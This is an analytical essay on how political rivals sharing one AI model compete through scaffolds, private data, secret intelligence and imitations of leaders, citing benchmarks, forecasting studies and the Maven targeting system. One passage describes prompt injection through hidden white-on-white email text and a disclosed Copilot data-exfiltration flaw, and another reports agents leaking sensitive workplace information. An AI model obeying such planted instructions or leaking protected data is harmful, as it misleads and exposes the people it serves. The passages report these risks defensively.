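Money doesn't remove the problem of shared mistakes, however. Suppose each agent's forecast has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The average of n forecasts then has an error of

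σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

| Agents | Error left if ρ = 0 | Error left if ρ = 0.3 | Error left if ρ = 0.6 | Pairs of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 58% | 73% | 86% | 3 |
| 10 | 32% | 61% | 80% | 45 |
| 100 | 10% | 55% | 78% | 4,950 |

If agents' errors have a correlation of 0.6, a hundred agents are barely better than ten, and no number of them can match two independent agents. Copies of one model with the same prompt and search results could easily be this correlated. The number of pairs that might need to share information also grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Using a coordinator avoids most of these exchanges, but the coordinator of a hundred agents has to read a hundred reports.

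The forecasting results fit this pattern. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2. Nearly all the gain came with the second bot. Very large teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. This decline has a different cause, since a team of every bot includes the bad ones.

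A party that wants more from its agents should therefore make them differ, such as by having one argue for staying in the coalition and another for leaving. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which mixed teams beat larger, more uniform ones.

### How long a better scaffold stays better

Scaffolds are software, and many of the best are public. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), a test of AI systems on ten unpublished mathematics problems, posted the code for the scaffolds it used. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the best open-source bot came 11th of 173, and hobbyists built seven of the top ten. A small party could never build a data centre, but with one good programmer it could build a respectable scaffold.

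Providers also build scaffolds into their products, so both rivals can buy the same one. On SWE-bench, Guo and colleagues found that the providers' own scaffolds scored 2 to 4 points higher than the best open-source ones for recent Claude and Gemini models. But on Terminal-Bench, the providers' scaffolds, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, were the weakest for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 20 points behind third-party ones. A rival that accepts the default scaffold may be giving up a lot of performance.

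Newer models might make scaffolds unnecessary, since developers now train models to plan and check their own work. Results on Terminal-Bench give this some support, as two scaffolds were 14.4 points apart with GPT-5 and 8.9 points apart with GPT-5.2. Starace's results suggest that the effect depends on difficulty, because better models seem to need less help with tasks they can nearly do alone but about as much as before with harder ones. On the easier questions, the gap between scaffolds shrank from 25 points for Anthropic's smallest model to 13 for the middle one and 3 for the largest. On the harder questions, the gaps for the same models were 26, 22 and 28 points.

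Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that no model can do without a scaffold, because something has to feed the results of its actions back to it. This is true, but a simple scaffold may do that well enough. They also point out that a scaffold's assumptions can go out of date faster than models improve. An elaborate scaffold built for last year's model may now hinder a newer one, while a rival's hundred-line scaffold still works.

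Tuning a scaffold to one's own tasks is harder to copy. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that automatically rewrote a scaffold for GPT-5.4 and raised its Terminal-Bench score from 69.7 to 77.0 per cent. This was possible because every change could be scored. A political party has no such score for its strategy as a whole, but it may have one for smaller questions. If its whips have recorded for ten years how they expected each member to vote, the party can test every change to its scaffold against how those members actually voted. A rival that copied the code would have the current version, but without the whips' record it could not tell whether its next change was an improvement.

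## Connecting private data to a shared model

The whips' ten years of notes were not in any model's training data, so a model can use them only if the party gives it the relevant ones. Both rivals start with the same model, which has no information that isn't public. What each side can add depends on the records it holds and on whether anyone has done the tedious work of making them readable.

### From an archive to an answer

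Suppose a party has 50,000 notes on members, activists and local disputes, scattered across spreadsheets, emails and scanned letters. Someone first has to clean the notes and link those about the same person. One file has "Maria Schmidt, 14 Mill Lane" and another has "M. Schmidt, 14 Mill Ln". A strict matching rule treats these as two people, while a loose one may merge Maria with her sister Monika. Even a full name and date of birth may not identify a single person. If 2,000 people share a name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, about 90 pairs will also share a birth date. Models can now do much of this work, but staff still have to check the doubtful cases.

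A language model connected to a database that matches records wrongly would repeat the mistakes in fluent prose, and checks of American voter rolls show how many people such mistakes could affect. States use SAVE, a federal data system, to look for non-citizens among registered voters. They made some 60 million voter checks between January 2025 and April 2026, according to Hutzler's *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges* (2026), so even an error rate of one in a thousand would mean 60,000 errors. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) describes an examination of the program in which 22 per cent of the people flagged turned out to be citizens. Singh's *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program* (2026) warned that misuse of the tool could disenfranchise Americans. A lower court found that the overhauled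 system violated federal privacy protections, but the Supreme Court has allowed its use, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

The party also has to decide who may see what, and the scaffold has to enforce it. Without such permissions, an intern could ask the model who has been complaining about the leader and get an answer from the chief whip's private file. Rules that are too strict also cause harm, because the model then answers without the note it needed and nobody notices. Rivals who share a supplier are also exposed to its faults. In December 2015 a software error at NGP VAN, which kept voter data for both Hillary Clinton's and Bernie Sanders's campaigns, briefly let Sanders's staff search Clinton's lists.

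Agents also leak information that they have permission to read. *CI-Work* (2026) gave workplace agents tasks that typically involved four pieces of information to pass on and four sensitive ones to withhold. The rate of privacy violations ranged from 15.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9 per cent for Grok-3. If leaking a note would be disastrous, the party should deny the agent access to it rather than rely on the agent to withhold it.

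Most organisations then use retrieval. Software cuts the documents into passages, searches them when someone asks a question, and adds the best matches to the prompt. If each note is 300 tokens long, 25 of them cost less than 4 cents to read at GPT-5.6 Sol's list price. Reading all 50,000 would cost $75 per question and exceed the context window many times over. But if the search ranks the crucial note 26th, that note is left out of the prompt.

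Live queries suit facts that change daily. The model writes a database query, runs it through a tool and reads the result. An engineer has to build and maintain the connection, and a query can run without errors but return the wrong data, such as a count that includes members who resigned last year. The records can also be out of date. If nobody has updated a member's record since the last leadership contest, the model will retrieve their old loyalties.

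A party can also train the model further on its own documents if it has the weights or the provider allows it, though it then no longer has quite the same model as its rival. It must pay for the training and repeat it as facts change, and it can't easily remove a single fact from the model or hide one from some users. Further training is therefore better for teaching the model the party's style than for keeping it up to date on facts such as who is wavering this week.

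Opponents can exploit all of these routes. A model receives its instructions and its documents as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions that appear in a document. A rival could email the party's public inbox with a line of white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant to report that the liberals are loyal. In June 2025 the firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since fixed, that let an outsider's email make the assistant send out internal data without the user clicking on anything. A forged canvassing report could also mislead a model, as it could a campaign manager, even if it contained no instructions.

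### What each side has to connect

| Holder | Data | Usable now | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Tax and identity registers | Usually, within one ministry | Different identifiers in each system, and laws against combining them |
| Armed forces and intelligence services | Intercepts and informants' reports | Partly | Separate classified networks, and sources whose names few people may know |
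| Established party | Voter file and canvassing notes | The voter file, mostly | Local spreadsheets and private abbreviations |
| Opposition movement or journalists | Leaked documents | Rarely at first | Scans, odd file formats and possible forgeries |
| Any party with active members | Local knowledge | No | Nobody has written it down |

A government has far more data than anyone else, but how much of it an AI adviser can use depends on past administrative choices. Estonia gives every resident a personal code that its registers share, and a national exchange system lets one agency query another's records. A country where each ministry uses its own ID numbers must first work out which records belong to the same person, for millions of people.

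Leaked documents also take work to use. The Panama Papers were 11.5 million files leaked from a law firm that sold offshore companies. Several hundred journalists spent about a year on them before publishing in 2016. A model could now read such files much faster, but someone would still have to verify that they were genuine.

Local knowledge is the one kind of data in which a poor movement might have an advantage over a government. A branch secretary may know that the mayor and the union leader haven't spoken since a wedding in 2019, which isn't in any official register. An agent could interview 400 branch secretaries in an evening, much as Claude interviewed the participants in Anthropic's office market. The resulting file would be small, recent and in one format, so it might be ready to use long before a ministry had agreed on access to its own tax records.

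### The same model with and without the data

Nobody seems to have published a test of this in a political party, but companies have similar problems. In *TILES*, Sriram, Nagrecha and Gao (2026) gave five models 42 tasks involved in moving a company to new business software. Each model answered once from the task alone and once with 25 passages from notes about that company's systems.

The passages raised average accuracy from 58.3 to 87.2 per cent, but the gain depended on where the answer was. On 14 tasks whose answers existed only in the customer's systems, the models scored about 23 per cent without the passages and gained 64.3 points with them. They gained 18.1 points when the answer was in public documentation. On 11 tasks where the prompt contained everything necessary, they gained 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Private data therefore helps a party a great deal with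 questions that only its own records can answer, but very little with drafting a bill from a complete brief.

The data also mattered more than the choice of model. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, scored 81.9 per cent with the notes, while Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest, scored 65.9 per cent without them. The notes narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 22.2 points to 8.4.

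Retrieval sometimes lowered scores. On tasks about manufacturing data, it reduced Opus 4.8's score from 98.8 to 90.8 per cent, probably because irrelevant passages interfered with its use of information it had already learned. An agent that searched only one section of the collection scored about 6 per cent on one task because a broad finance document kept outranking the specific notes it needed. Moving those notes to their own topic raised the score to about 72 per cent.

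These figures are probably close to a best case. Tessera Labs, which built the benchmark, also sells the system, and all 42 tasks concern one customer. Practitioners had written many of the notes so that each gave one fact, its source and when it applied, and few party archives are written this way.

*ENTLORE* (Zheng, Wu and Liu, 2026) used messier material, 2,341 routine documents from a real company with the names changed. It tested eight models on 907 questions, and the table shows the average accuracy.

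| What the model could use | Fact stated in one document | Facts spread over several documents | Connection that no document states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.6% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Keyword search | 62.4% | 51.4% | 34.0% |
| Search by similarity of meaning | 46.1% | 32.5% | 18.9% |
| An agent repeating the search by meaning | 48.5% | 35.6% | 13.5% |
| A map of linked people, projects and systems | 63.2% | 45.3% | 36.2% |
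| The right documents, supplied directly | 87.4% | 93.8% | 69.6% |

Plain keyword search did about as well as the elaborate map on single facts, so a party with one programmer can get much of the benefit. The agent did poorly partly because the rules counted running out of its allowance without submitting an answer as a mistake.

The last column is closest to political intelligence. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, one document shows an engineer working on a module and others show that the module is part of a project, but none states that the engineer works on the project. A party's files might likewise show that a councillor runs a water campaign and that a rival party pays for it, without anyone having connected the two facts. Even when given the right documents, the models missed about 30 per cent of such connections.

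In a simulated organisation, withholding key documents such as status summaries cut the rate of completed tasks by about 50 points, according to *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026). But a model judged completion from those same documents, so part of the drop may be finished tasks that were not counted because the documents were missing.

### Maven and the school in Minab

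The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the American military, joins private data on a much larger scale. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it replaced "eight or nine systems" that commanders had consulted separately. Palantir added Anthropic's Claude in late 2024. Commanders could then request a list of targets, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

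The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 325 a day after the first day. There is no published estimate of the pace without Maven, and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before.

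By July the commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

On the first day, a strike hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Lyngaas, of CNN, cites an Iranian state media figure of at least 168 children.

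The United States already had information that should have prevented the attack on an Iranian primary school. American records classed the site as military, but commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. An intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the change in 2019, but the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's account of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its entry.

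That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. The Defense Intelligence Agency launched its replacement, MARS, eight years ago and is still developing it, according to Axios' *Palantir fights Pentagon over key intelligence contract* (2026). Palantir, which wants to sell the agency a system, claims that the agency is wasting money by building its own. Some targeting experts suggest automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps. In this case, a rival with a recent map and no secret intelligence would have had more accurate information.

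Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed analysts who missed the changes or failed to enter them. By September, press reports on the Pentagon's inquiry also blamed over-reliance on AI. According to CCTV's summary, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also cites cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

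A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, according to CCTV. It can be true both that people left the entry out of date and that misplaced trust in the software made it less likely that anyone would catch the mistake.

Speed makes such mistakes harder to catch. Suppose 1 per cent of the entries in a target database are wrong. A force that strikes ten targets a day hits a wrong one about every ten days, so it can investigate each mistake before it makes the next. If it strikes 1,000 a day, it hits about ten wrong targets in a day, before it has had time to investigate the first.

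The Pentagon has not published its findings, so these accounts rest largely on unnamed officials. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that the report had been almost finished for months, and that advisers to the defence secretary had told staff it would be withheld until after 3 November at the earliest. It was still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

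### Sending secrets to a provider

A question to a provider's model shows the provider what a party is worried about, and retrieval sends some of the party's notes along with it. If each question drew 25 notes at random from the archive of 50,000, 2,000 questions would send the provider about 63 per cent of the archive. In practice the share would be smaller because the questions would keep returning to the same few people, but the notes on those people are the ones the party would least like to disclose.

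Business customers can often get a contract under which the provider neither stores their data nor trains on it. Ordinary subscribers have less protection. From May to September 2025, a court order in the New York Times's copyright case required OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, except those of customers with zero-retention contracts. The order would have covered a small party using consumer subscriptions.

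Militaries can have a model installed where the provider can't see their prompts. Fortune (2026) reports that after American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir about the use of its AI in the raid, so Anthropic presumably couldn't read the prompts itself. The Pentagon still depended on Anthropic for the model, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described discovering this dependence as a shock.

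Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says the Pentagon has since replaced Anthropic's model with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If so, the joined data was harder to replace than the model, although Palantir has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells the service that joins the data. Palantir and its partner Armada have also placed mobile data centres near battlefields, which lets forces process data on the spot (OECD, 2026, *Palantir Deploys AI-Powered Mobile Data Centers in War Zones*).

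A party that runs an open-weight model on its own server doesn't have to send its data to a provider, and it may lose little by doing so. With keyword search, the open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.6 found 64.9 and 63.8 per cent of the single facts in Zheng and colleagues' test, compared with 63.0 per cent for GPT-5.4. A party without a server can replace names with codes before it sends anything, as Zheng and colleagues did with their documents, but a description such as "the farmers' leader who threatened to quit over two budgets" can still identify someone.

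Owning the server doesn't keep out hackers, however. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole thousands of emails from the Democratic National Committee's own network. A political party with one part-time technician may be safer from hackers if a large provider hosts its data, but safer from the provider's government if it uses its own server. The better choice depends on which threat the party has more reason to fear.

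## What secret information is worth in a political contest

Giving a model one company's records greatly raised its score on questions that only those records could answer. But when two rivals share a model, the one with better secrets won't necessarily win, because a better answer helps a side only if it leads to a better decision. In politics, a secret's value also depends on whether the other side knows about it or planted it.

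### Pricing a secret

The value of a piece of information is how much better someone can expect to do by deciding with it than without it. Suppose a prime minister can call an early election or wait. Winning an early election is worth 10 points, losing it is worth −10, and waiting is worth 0. At even odds, calling the election is worth 0 on average, so the prime minister may as well wait.

Now suppose an aide brings a secret report that is right 80 per cent of the time. Half the time it predicts a win, and the prime minister calls the election. The party then wins four times in five, for an average payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. The other half of the time it predicts a loss, and the prime minister waits and gets 0. Averaged over both predictions, the report is worth 3. A report that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth 1. In general, a report with accuracy a of at least one half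 is worth 10a − 5, so even perfect foresight would be worth only 5.

These values assume that the prime minister could otherwise do no better than a coin toss. The table shows how much the 80 per cent report adds when there is also a free public forecast whose errors are independent of the report's.

| Accuracy of the free forecast | Value of the free forecast alone | What the secret report adds |
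|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3 |
| 60% | 1 | 2 |
| 70% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 3 | 0 |
| 90% | 4 | 0 |

Once the free forecast is as accurate as the secret report, the report no longer helps in deciding whether to call the election. If the two disagree, the odds return to even, and calling the election is no better than waiting. The report would still have some value for a decision with more options, such as how much to spend in each constituency.

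A shared model could therefore make secrets less valuable by improving the free forecast for everyone. The best forecasting bots already match professionals on public questions. But public sources contain almost no information about whether the farmers' leader has privately promised to vote against the budget. The free forecast is close to a coin toss on a question like that, so the party with the report keeps nearly all of its 3 points.

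### When knowing more does harm

A prime minister who faced uncertainty but no opponent could never lose by learning more, because they could always ignore the extra information and decide as before. The statistician David Blackwell proved this in the early 1950s. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the usual reading of his theorem, that adding noise to what a lone decision-maker observes can't raise the expected payoff.

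More information can leave a decision-maker worse off when an opponent knows what the decision-maker knows. Bertschinger and colleagues use the example of two competing manufacturers, illustrated here with invented numbers. The price is 12 minus the total number of units the firms make, and production costs nothing. If both firms choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing its own, the first firm makes 6 units. The second firm's best reply is to make 3, so the price falls to 3. The first firm now earns 18, and the second earns only 9, even though it knows more than before.

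The second firm would like to ignore what it saw and make 4 units. But with 6 units already on the market, that would earn it only 8, and the first firm knows this. The same can happen when two opposition parties want to stand in one constituency and will both lose if they split the vote. If the first party knows that the second will hear of its nomination, it can nominate early and leave the second to withdraw.

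In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, extra information can't hurt the player who receives it, according to *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020). A better-informed player can still use any plan it had before, so the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does can't fall, and in equilibrium each side gets exactly that payoff. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* finds that when both players hold secrets, each still gains from knowing more.

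Outside zero-sum games, giving one player information can help both players, help only the player who receives it, help only the other player, or hurt both. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) give examples of each in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*. They also show that the zero-sum result requires the players to start from the same beliefs. An election between two parties is nearly zero-sum, but coalition talks and crises between two nuclear powers are not. Coalition partners, for example, both lose if the government falls at a bad time.

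Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that these examples compare two separate games, one with an uninformed player and one with an informed player. If both possibilities are part of one larger game, a player can't end up worse off when only that player's information improves. On this view, the second manufacturer loses because the first knows it is being watched, and the second would not have lost by watching in secret.

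A party should therefore try to hide what it knows, but using information tends to reveal it. During the Second World War, when British forces learned of an enemy convoy from decoded messages, they often sent a reconnaissance plane for the crews to see, so that the attack would seem to result from an ordinary sighting. An opposition party that rebuts a policy an hour before the government announces it reveals that it has a source.

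### Secret and open forecasts

The best-known evidence that secrets are overrated comes from forecasting projects funded by American intelligence agencies. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes a prediction market that opened on the agencies' classified network in 2010. Analysts used points to trade shares in future events, and the price of a share served as the event's estimated probability. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts before the funding ran out in 2020.

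From 2010 to 2015 the agencies also funded a forecasting competition for outside researchers. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won with volunteers who had no access to secrets. It trained them, put them in teams, and gave more weight to the best, whom it called superforecasters. Samotin and colleagues report that the competition's forecasts were more accurate than the classified market's.

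When volunteer forecasters used a prediction market, they did about as well as analysts who had a market of their own and classified information, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. The review calls the common belief that superforecasters beat the analysts by 30 per cent a misconception. That figure compares the analysts' market with the project's best formula for combining forecasts, which drew on ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. Such formulas generally beat thinly traded markets, whoever is forecasting.

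A tie still counts against the idea that secrets decide contests, since the analysts had classified reports while the other side relied on newspapers. But the analysts may not have been answering questions in their own fields. A commenter on the review by technicalities and colleagues pointed out that a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble as a break from work. The questions also had to have answers that would eventually become public, which probably favoured people who relied on public sources.

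Another comparison, published in 2018, tested the classified market against the agencies' written reports on 99 questions drawn from 41 reports. The reports gave their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong, these estimates had an average error of 0.416, compared with 0.302 for the market. Traders in the market could use later news, but when the analysts also took current events into account, their average error was still 0.394.

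The psychologist David Mandel objected that the readers had let their own opinions influence their estimates. Across the five readers, the accuracy of their own forecasts had a 0.98 correlation with the accuracy of the forecasts they attributed to the reports. The readers' own forecasts were also about as accurate as the market's. Everyone involved had a security clearance, so this test compares forecasting methods and provides little evidence about the value of secrets.

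Traditional intelligence analysis can be very accurate. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored more than 1,500 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made over about six years. The forecasts were well calibrated, meaning events given a 70 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time. The small errors came mostly from underconfidence, according to the magazine Policy Options, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. But the study had no comparison team working only from newspapers, so nobody knows how much of this accuracy came from secret information.

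Open forecasts can be well calibrated too. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports that the open market Hypermind had an average calibration error of less than one percentage point over 1,141 questions, although these are the operator's own figures. Forecasters also differ in how well they use the same sources. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* studied 743 participants in a forecasting tournament and found that some were consistently better than others. Political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork all helped predict which forecasters did better.

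The American agencies hardly used the open methods or their own market. One official estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times over its lifetime. Of the 25 national security professionals Samotin and colleagues interviewed, 60 per cent gave reasons related to bureaucratic politics, 56 per cent said decision-makers had little interest in probabilities, and 48 per cent said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were.

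People may also trust information too much because it is secret. The same commenter cited experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information. In the election example, a prime minister who follows a secret report that is 70 per cent accurate instead of a free forecast that is 80 per cent accurate loses a point on average by having the secret.

### Models that know but don't gain

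A secret is valuable only if it is true, relevant, and improves what the adviser does. Negotiation is a good test of this because researchers can tell a model what the other side wants and see whether the model gets a better deal.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called TERMS-Bench, in which 13 models each haggled over a price with a computer program in 1,800 negotiations. The models had to infer the program's hidden price limit, urgency and bargaining style from its offers and messages. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, capturing 69 per cent of the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits. GPT-4o-mini captured 19 per cent, less than a simple rule that always conceded 30 per cent of the remaining distance to its limit.

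The researchers then gave the models, before each move, the exact probabilities that a perfect statistician would assign to the program's hidden traits. This closed only 1 per cent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's results and those of a calculated reference strategy. When the researchers told it the actual traits, it did better than the reference strategy. For Grok 4.20, the probabilities closed 18 per cent of the gap, and knowing the actual traits closed the rest. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from either kind of information.

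Political intelligence mostly consists of probabilities, so the weaker result is the more relevant one. If the whips think a member has a 70 per cent chance of defecting, a model that knows this may bargain no better than one that has to guess. Honest hints even seemed to do harm, since all 13 models got worse deals when the program's messages reflected its bargaining style than when they gave little away, though for four models the difference could have been chance.

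*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested a negotiation with more to trade. Two copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-235B bargained over a car, with ten terms including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some conditions, one or both copies received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 trials. In the table, a score of 0 means a side did no better than walking away, and 1 means it got its ideal deal.

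| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The seller's loss is less than two standard errors and could be noise, but neither result suggests that having the list helped the seller.

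The models' working text usually identified the other side's priorities correctly and early. But the sellers used the buyer's priorities as a guide to what they should concede, and asked for little in return. They gave up their preferred model of car or interior and got almost the same price as when the buyer gave way. Requiring both sides to write down what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer didn't make the deals more efficient, and more of the informed negotiations ended without a deal.

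This may be partly a weakness of the models tested. Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment only with DeepSeek-R1, another older model, and cite earlier work in which models did exploit private information when haggling over a single price. A party could also have people decide how to use the secret and let the model handle the wording.

Patience may matter more than secrets in a negotiation. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models over supply contracts. The buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, while the seller knew only that both were equally likely. Both sides knew how much each lost with every round of delay. On average, the buyer got 71 per cent of the gains when it was much more patient than the seller, and 40 per cent when the seller was much more patient.

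The experiment's main factors together explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in this split. Patience accounted for 90 per cent of that explained variation, and the buyer's level of demand for 2 per cent. Every buyer knew its own demand, so the 2 per cent doesn't measure what a buyer would have lost by not knowing it, or what a seller would have gained by finding out.

The buyers seemed to make poor use of their secret. A buyer with high demand can sometimes get a better price by pretending that demand is low, but Liang and Xu classified only about 14 per cent of these buyers' turns, on average, as attempts to do so. The buyers tried it least when they were impatient, which is when they had the most reason to in theory. If coalition talks work similarly, a small party that can stay out of government for a year may get more than one that knows its partner's limits but needs a deal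 within days.

### Planted secrets

A rival who discovers a source may prefer to control it rather than close it down. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the opposition controls the source of the prime minister's report, which is otherwise 80 per cent accurate, and makes it wrong every time. The report's accuracy then falls to 60 per cent and its value from 3 points to 1. If the chance is three in eight, the report is worthless. If it is one in two, a prime minister who suspects nothing and follows the report does one point worse on average than with no source.

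A source controlled by the other side is usually right, because otherwise nobody would believe it when it mattered. By 1944 Britain controlled Germany's spies on its territory and had them send home much accurate information. It then used them to suggest that the main Allied landing would come near Calais. German commanders kept strong forces there for weeks after the landings in Normandy.

A shared model could make this kind of deception easier to prepare. A rival can test a forged memo on its own copy of the model and revise the memo until the model treats it as genuine. But the rival can't test the memo against the other side's private files, so the other side still has some protection if it checks each new document against its own records.

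### The autocrat's information problem

A ruling party that controls the police, the press and the statistics office has far more data than its opponents, but much of it may be wrong. The economist Ronald Wintrobe argues in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998) that the more power a ruler has to punish disloyalty, the more reason everyone has to fake loyalty, and the harder it is for the ruler to know who would stay loyal in a crisis.

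Frightened or ambitious officials report the numbers their superiors want. In 1958, during China's Great Leap Forward, official reports put the grain harvest at 375 million tonnes, when it was probably about 200 million. The state took grain from the villages as if the reports were true, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

Ordinary citizens hide their views as well. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. Suppose 45 per cent of voters support the government, and one in five of the rest tell pollsters that they do. The government's polls will then show about 56 per cent support. Polling a million people instead of a thousand would cut the margin of error from about three points to about a tenth of a point, but the poll would still overstate support by about 11 points. An opposition party that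 has had a few hundred honest conversations with voters could have a better estimate.

Mistaken intelligence may have ended Indira Gandhi's first period as prime minister of India. She had ruled under a state of emergency since 1975, with opponents in prison and the press censored. In January 1977 she called an election, reportedly after intelligence officials had predicted she would win. Her party lost badly, and she lost her own seat in parliament.

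A language model has no career to protect, so it might tell a ruler that the reports look too good to be true. But it would need honest figures to compare them with, and it won't have any if frightened officials wrote every document it can retrieve.

### What surveillance can replace

A modern state may not need to ask people what they think. Satellite images can show how much grain is in the fields, and phones, bank cards and private messages record what people do. Bank records may show that a civil servant who praises the president in every survey is moving savings abroad. Models make this reply to Wintrobe and Kuran stronger, because they can read millions of messages that no police force had the staff to read.

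Surveillance is most useful for decisions about particular people. Phone records can help police find the organisers of a strike by showing who called whom and who met afterwards. Surveillance is less useful for deciding whether to risk an election, because that depends on what people would do if they felt safe. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million, but the state still collapsed within months. The revolution surprised its citizens too. In a survey a year later, which Kuran cites, only 5 per cent of East Germans said they had expected it.

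Kuran's explanation implies that even perfect knowledge of people's views might not have been enough. In a hypothetical country of ten citizens, one will protest alone. Two will join once two others are protesting, the next once three are, and so on up to eight, while the tenth never will. Only the first person protests, and the country looks calm. If one of the two who needed two companions becomes slightly braver and needs only one, nine of the ten end up protesting. A ruler would have to measure each person's courage very precisely to distinguish the two cases.

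People who know they are being watched also change their behavior. They leave their phones at home or talk in code, so the state's records become least reliable for the people it most wants to understand.

Some autocrats get better information by tolerating complaints. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left a lot of harsh criticism of the government online and mainly removed posts that might bring people together to act. The remaining complaints can show the leadership which local officials are failing. But the complaints are public, so an opponent abroad with the same model can read them too.

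## Imitating particular leaders and electorates

A party with no source inside a rival's office can still ask its model to play the rival. It might tell the model to answer as the farmers' leader would, then propose an early election and note the reply. A digital twin is a model prompted or trained to answer as one person would. In January 2025 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built a chatbot that let its analysts question imitations of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Anyone can make a twin from public speeches, so any advantage depends on whether private records improve the imitation.

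### Building a twin and marking its answers

A twin needs a record of what the person has said or written, such as speeches, an interview, private messages or survey answers. The whole record can go into the model's prompt if it is short; otherwise the twin needs retrieval. With an instruction in the prompt to stay in character, the twin can then answer questions nobody has asked the real person.

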